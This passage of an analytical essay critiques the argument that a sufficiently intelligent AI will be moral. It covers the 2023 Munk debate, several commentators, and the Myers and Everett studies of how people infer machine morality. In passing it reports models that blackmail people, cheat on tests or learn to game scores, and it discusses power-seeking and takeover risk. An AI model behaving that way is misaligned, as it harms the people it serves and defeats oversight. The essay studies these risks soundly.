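The version that learns only to follow instructions is the hardest to train. Raw models need some training to answer questions reliably, but ordinary examples of helpful assistants also teach them to behave well. The raw text isn't neutral either, since it contains both stories about murderous robots and conversations with well-behaved chatbots. Researchers could repeat the experiment without some of this material to see how much it affects the results.

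If Tom's strong claim is right, misbehaviour should fall as models get larger, even among those trained only to follow instructions. The studies so far give little reason to expect this. The weaker claim about alignment by default is more plausible. It predicts that a small amount of safety training will have a large effect, and it would gain further support if larger models needed less of it. Kutasov and colleagues got their best result in the table with a set of advice examples one twenty-eighth the size of the set of temptations that worked about as well. But they also warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to game its score if its other training rewarded that.

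The versions with a harmful goal would test whether intelligence protects good values once a model has them. If it does, larger models should need far more harmful training before their values change, or should return to their earlier values afterwards. If the same few thousand examples corrupt large and small models equally easily, a company can't rely on intelligence to protect its model from a bad batch of training data.

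## How the argument is used to dismiss risk, and why people find it natural

Tom can accept that current models sometimes blackmail people and cheat on tests, and still tell Maya not to worry about a takeover. He says people are safe either way, because a machine that behaves like that is too stupid to take over the world, and one intelligent enough to do it would be too intelligent to want to.

Mitchell made a similar argument in a public debate in Toronto in 2023. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, she called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but lacks common sense. She also said it would make no sense to give a machine without common sense unchecked autonomy and resources. On this view, an intelligent machine would understand what people want, and nobody would give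 much power to an unintelligent one.

### The gap between "dangerous" and "truly intelligent"

This dilemma leaves out machines that are capable enough to do serious harm but not "truly intelligent" in Tom's sense. Suppose that ability runs from 0 to 100, that serious harm becomes possible at 60, and that true intelligence, along with the good behaviour it brings, starts at 90. Every machine from 60 up to 90 is then dangerous. If the best machines improve by 5 points a year, people will live with dangerous ones for six years before the first truly intelligent one arrives.

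Tom makes the problem worse when he defends his claim by raising the standard. If Maya shows him a machine at 92 that has misbehaved, he may say that true intelligence must start at 95. The gap then grows from 30 points to 35, and the wait from six years to seven. If good behaviour is part of his definition, even a machine at 100 with bad goals wouldn't qualify as truly intelligent, so the dangerous range has no upper end.

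He could close the gap by lowering the standard for true intelligence to 60, but he would then be predicting that every machine able to do serious harm will behave well, which needs evidence. Or he could argue that nothing below 90 can do serious harm. Morari argues something like this. He says that simple things such as viruses and fires can do great damage, but "They wound; they do not rule." In his view, steering events across a whole planet takes an understanding of many fields at once, and people can control narrow AI systems precisely because they are narrow.

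He may be right about what ruling requires, but people also want to avoid being harmed. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century without understanding anything. The risky "transition period" that Morari concedes is the gap between 60 and 90.

Putting ability on a single scale also makes the dilemma look stronger than it is. A real machine might score 95 at breaking into computers and 50 at judging what people would want. Tom could truthfully say that the machine lacked an important part of intelligence, but it could still break into computers.

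### From the argument to policy

In her 2019 article, Mitchell concluded that without more insight into intelligence, speculation about aligning superintelligent machines "cannot serve as a basis for A.I policy in the real world". She was answering Bostrom and Russell, who think that even a small chance of catastrophe from such machines is a reason to start preparing.

If people understand intelligence as poorly as she says, they should distrust both confident forecasts of disaster and her own confidence that a generally intelligent machine would have common sense and good values. Governments plan evacuations even though geologists often can't say when a volcano will erupt, and they can likewise regulate AI without a theory of intelligence. They can require a company to find out whether its model can break into a power station's computers, and whether it stops when someone tells it to.

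Mitchell had also debated Russell on a podcast before the Toronto event. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* recounts her saying that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. The post's author thinks Russell was using "intelligence" to mean capability, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful.

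The author defends Mitchell's usage as normal English. A corporation that pursues one rigid, short-sighted goal very effectively may seem powerful but not intelligent, while people might well call a dog intelligent because of how it responds to them. The author wishes Russell and Mitchell had noticed that they were using the word differently and had discussed whether machines with Russell's kind of intelligence but not Mitchell's would be dangerous. Mitchell would have had to answer that question even if she had kept her definition.

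Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, made a related argument in 2017 in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, published in Skeptic, and in *Apocalypse A.I.*, a Scientific American column. The column says that a computer that "wants" to turn the world into paperclips would need emotions. This resembles Tom's argument, with "want" in place of "intelligent". If wanting requires feelings, then a machine without feelings doesn't want to make paperclips, but it can still make them.

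In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Émile Torres (2017) replied to the Skeptic article with *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Torres points out that a bulldozer will wreck a city if someone wedges its throttle forward with a shoe, whether or not it feels anything. A heat-seeking missile, an example Torres takes from Häggström, is closer to what people worry about because it adjusts its course as its target moves. Torres also compares people to ants living where a builder wants to put houses. The builder destroys the colony without hating ants, because he is much more powerful than they are and wants something else.

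Torres also overstates the danger. Torres warns in the reply that goals "even slightly misaligned" with ours could lead to extinction, and compares getting values 90% right to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly. One wrong digit makes the call fail, but a cake with 90% of the right amount of sugar is still good. Torres would need evidence that a small error in values does as much damage as a wrong digit.

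#### The Munk debate

The Toronto debate, on June 22, 2023, was about whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that it doesn't. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* lists this as a win for Mitchell and LeCun because the organisers judge a debate by how many people change their minds.

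The result is weak evidence of which arguments persuaded people. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. Differences in who replied could easily account for a three-point change.

Von Wendt, who describes himself as heavily biased in favour of Bengio and Tegmark, summarised LeCun as thinking that intelligence is generally beneficial, and Mitchell as thinking that a superintelligent machine would understand what people really want. But these were not their main arguments. *Munk Debate on AI*, another account, describes Mitchell's central view as that superhuman AI is too far away to take seriously now.

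In response to the idea that intelligence is good in itself, one speaker said that a more intelligent Hitler would have done more harm. Tom could say that a truly intelligent Hitler would not have been Hitler. But by that standard the real Hitler wasn't truly intelligent, and he still started a world war.

#### Morari's reversal

Morari draws the boldest policy conclusion, that not building a superintelligence is more dangerous than building one. He argues that people know a great deal about the planet but are causing a mass extinction because they fail to act on that knowledge, and that a superintelligence would act on what it knew.

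Suppose Morari is right that a fully developed superintelligence would be safe. Suppose also that without one, humanity has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, or about 10% over a century, and that a superintelligence would remove this risk immediately. Building it is then the safer choice if the transition to superintelligence carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, but not if it carries a 20% risk. Morari's argument is about the end of the transition, so it can't show which of these two figures is closer to the truth.

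Even if building superintelligence is eventually the right choice, delaying it may be worthwhile. If ten more years of safety research would cut the risk of the transition from 20% to 10%, waiting would add about 1 percentage point of ordinary risk and remove 10 points of transition risk.

Company leaders can also base a safety plan on the idea that intelligence brings good behaviour, without denying the danger. One example is Musk's plan for a curious, truth-seeking AI, which he was still promoting in 2026. Such a plan at least gives engineers something to build and test.

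### Reasons for doubt that don't depend on the definition

People who use Tom's argument often have other reasons for doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe, and those reasons could be sound even if his argument is wrong.

Shermer quotes Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering, who lists five things that would have to happen. People would have to build an AI equal to a human. The AI would have to understand fully how it works, improve itself until it was superintelligent, and start consuming resources. People would then have to fail to turn it off. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. The result therefore depends on the probability of each step and on whether the steps are really separate. A reader of Shermer's column pointed out that it would be hard to stop an AI as clever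 as a person from learning how it works, so the first two steps may be almost one.

Shermer also says that no apocalyptic prediction has ever come true. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any particular prophet but weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of it.

Pinker points out that engineers test what they build. He writes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics and changed rules and designs. He thinks people who predict AI disaster forget this.

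Recent experience gives Pinker some support. Tests revealed that models would blackmail people, and Anthropic then found training that stopped later models from doing it in the same test. But mistakes in setting up other tests allowed models to attack real computer systems. People can learn from accidents only if they survive them, and tests help only if a machine behaves the same way elsewhere. The progress he describes also depended on people who took the dangers of machines seriously. If factory owners had believed that a well-designed machine could not injure anyone, they would have had little reason to put guards on the blades.

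LeCun likewise regards safety as an engineering problem. In The Hub's (2023) interviews with the four speakers, he compared it to making jet engines reliable. If people can't build superhuman AI safely, he said, "we're just not going to build it", just as they gave up plans for nuclear-powered cars and rockets. Tegmark's interview contains a reason to doubt this. Companies, armies and countries that refuse to let AI make their decisions may lose to rivals that do, a pressure that didn't exist for nuclear-powered cars.

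LeCun's confidence didn't extend to the chatbots of the time. He doubted that simply making such models larger could produce human-level intelligence, but said that if it could, they would be "intrinsically unsafe". He expected a more controllable design to replace them within five years. He had one in mind, but said nobody had built it, so nobody knew whether it would work. Language models still power the leading chatbots in 2026, so people who quote him to show that today's approach is safe misrepresent his view.

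He also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Baboons and chimpanzees have that desire because they evolved to live in hierarchies, he said, while orangutans don't, and engineers could build machines without it. This argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Bengio answered that a machine needn't like power to seek it, because it must survive and control its surroundings to achieve almost any goal. Researchers can measure how strong that pressure is in real systems.

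Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued against focusing on superintelligence, and its argument doesn't rely on any view of what intelligence is. It described claims that such systems were imminent as speculative and disputed, and warned that they could draw resources away from more certain problems. Anyone can check this kind of argument against the evidence, so a government that accepted it in 2023 could change its mind if AI improved faster than expected. Faster progress would not give a government that accepted Tom's definition a reason to reconsider it.

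### Why people expect intelligent machines to be moral

People come up with Tom's argument without help from philosophers. One reader of Shermer's column asked why a superintelligence would want to win at everyone else's expense, and added, "I wouldn't call that intelligence." Another said it was obvious that intelligence and pacifism go together, because each generation is cleverer and less violent than the last, and because violent crime rose when leaded petrol lowered children's intelligence. Lead may damage self-control as well as intelligence, so the crime figures don't show that cleverness makes people peaceful. Still, the reader was reasoning from evidence about human beings, and many people probably do the same less explicitly.

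In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) investigated how people make this inference. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and preregistered (recorded in advance) their plans for each one.

In Study 1a, 695 people in Britain each read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man. Some read that experts had rated the AI's or man's intelligence as extremely high, and others read that experts had rated it as very low. The rest read the same kind of report about morality. Participants were told to assume that the ratings were correct. They then said how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI or the man to be, on scales from 1 to 7.

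People expected the highly intelligent AI and the highly intelligent man to be more moral. Whether the description said "high" or "low" accounted for about 11% of the variation in moral ratings, leaving aside the variation explained by other factors in the analysis. People who read about low morality also expected lower intelligence, especially in the man, and the description accounted for about 15% of the variation in those ratings. Tom likewise infers low intelligence from bad behaviour, although the participants may have been guessing which traits usually go together rather than stating a definition.

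In Study 1b, 739 participants rated either the man or the AI before and after a breakthrough. The man or AI started out very low in either intelligence or morality, and the breakthrough dramatically raised that one quality. For the man it was a pill, and for the AI it was an advance in machine learning. When intelligence rose, moral ratings went up by about 0.2 points for the man and 1.1 points for the AI.

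#### Knowing what is right and caring about it

These participants may have meant only that an intelligent machine would know more about right and wrong, which is reasonable to expect. Studies 2a and 2b, with 353 and 362 participants, therefore measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. The competence questions covered how well the AI or the man could understand moral norms, predict good and bad outcomes, and explain why an action was wrong. The motivation questions covered how much either cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

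Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence only in the capability sense, as the ability to achieve "whatever goal" the AI or the man was working towards. A burglar who becomes better at achieving his goals doesn't usually become more concerned about his victims.

Participants still expected more intelligence to bring better motives. In Study 2a, which compared descriptions of high and low intelligence, the description accounted for about 50% of the variation in ratings of moral competence and 16% of the variation in ratings of moral motivation. In Study 2b, which used a sudden rise in intelligence, competence ratings rose by about 2.5 points for both the AI and the man. Motivation ratings rose by about 1.8 points for the AI and 0.8 for the man. Trust in the AI rose by about 2 points, while trust in the man hardly changed.

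There are more innocent explanations for part of this. One question asked how unbiased and impartial the AI would be, and a more capable AI might well make fewer biased judgments without caring more about anyone. Participants may also have assumed that OmegaAI's developers were decent people who had given it decent goals. Myers and Everett doubt that this assumption explains their results, because people made the same inference about humans and because the breakthrough changed only the AI's intelligence. But it could still matter, because someone who assumes OmegaAI is trying to help will expect a more capable version to be more helpful. Researchers could check by telling participants that the AI's only goal is to make paperclips and seeing whether an increase in intelligence still improves its moral ratings.

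#### More than a halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency for one good quality to make people think better of someone's other qualities. Myers and Everett argue that a simple halo effect can't explain their results, since it would raise every rating in much the same way. They found that intelligence raised ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation, and that several effects differed between the AI and the man. In Study 1b, greater morality also raised perceived intelligence more than greater intelligence raised perceived morality.

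That last difference comes from the ratings of the man. By their estimates, a rise in his morality added about 0.55 points to his perceived intelligence, while a rise in his intelligence added only 0.2 points to his perceived morality. For the AI, the two effects were nearly equal, at about 1.0 and 1.1 points. Their other evidence is better, though it doesn't rule out a halo effect alongside more specific beliefs about machines.

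The ratings of danger are the hardest for a halo effect to explain. If people simply thought better of an intelligent AI in every way, they should always have found it less dangerous. In the five main studies, greater intelligence had these effects on ratings of the AI:

| Study | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Higher | Higher | No effect |
| 1b | Higher | Higher | No reduction |
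| 2a | Competence and motivation higher | Higher | No effect |
| 2b | Competence and motivation higher | Higher | Slightly lower, on weak evidence |
| 3 | Competence and motivation higher | Higher | Higher |

In Study 2b, the average danger rating for the AI fell by about 0.4 points, but the researchers calculated that the results were about equally probable whether or not intelligence had an effect. In Study 3, 365 people directly estimated how much a rise in intelligence would change each quality. They expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

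These answers needn't contradict each other. Myers and Everett suggest that people see a more intelligent AI as more able to do harm but less inclined to, and that the first belief raises their danger ratings while the second lowers them. In Study 3, participants who expected a larger improvement in moral motivation tended to expect less danger, whereas expecting better moral competence made no clear difference. So Tom's argument may reassure people mainly because they expect an intelligent AI to have good motives.

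Pinker has accused people who fear AI of projecting male ambition onto machines. The participants in these studies seem to have projected kindness onto them, which is no more reliable for predicting what a machine will do.

The participants were nearly all British and rated imaginary agents from short descriptions, so people elsewhere, or people who have used an AI system for months, might answer differently. Myers and Everett also mention an earlier study by Koverola and colleagues, in which people associated superhuman intelligence from brain implants and similar technology with immorality. People's expectations therefore seem to depend on the source of the intelligence as well as its level.

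More capable models tend to agree more closely with people's moral judgments, which Myers and Everett attribute largely to developers' work on safety. Their main worry is that voters and politicians will stop asking for that work if they think intelligence alone is responsible.
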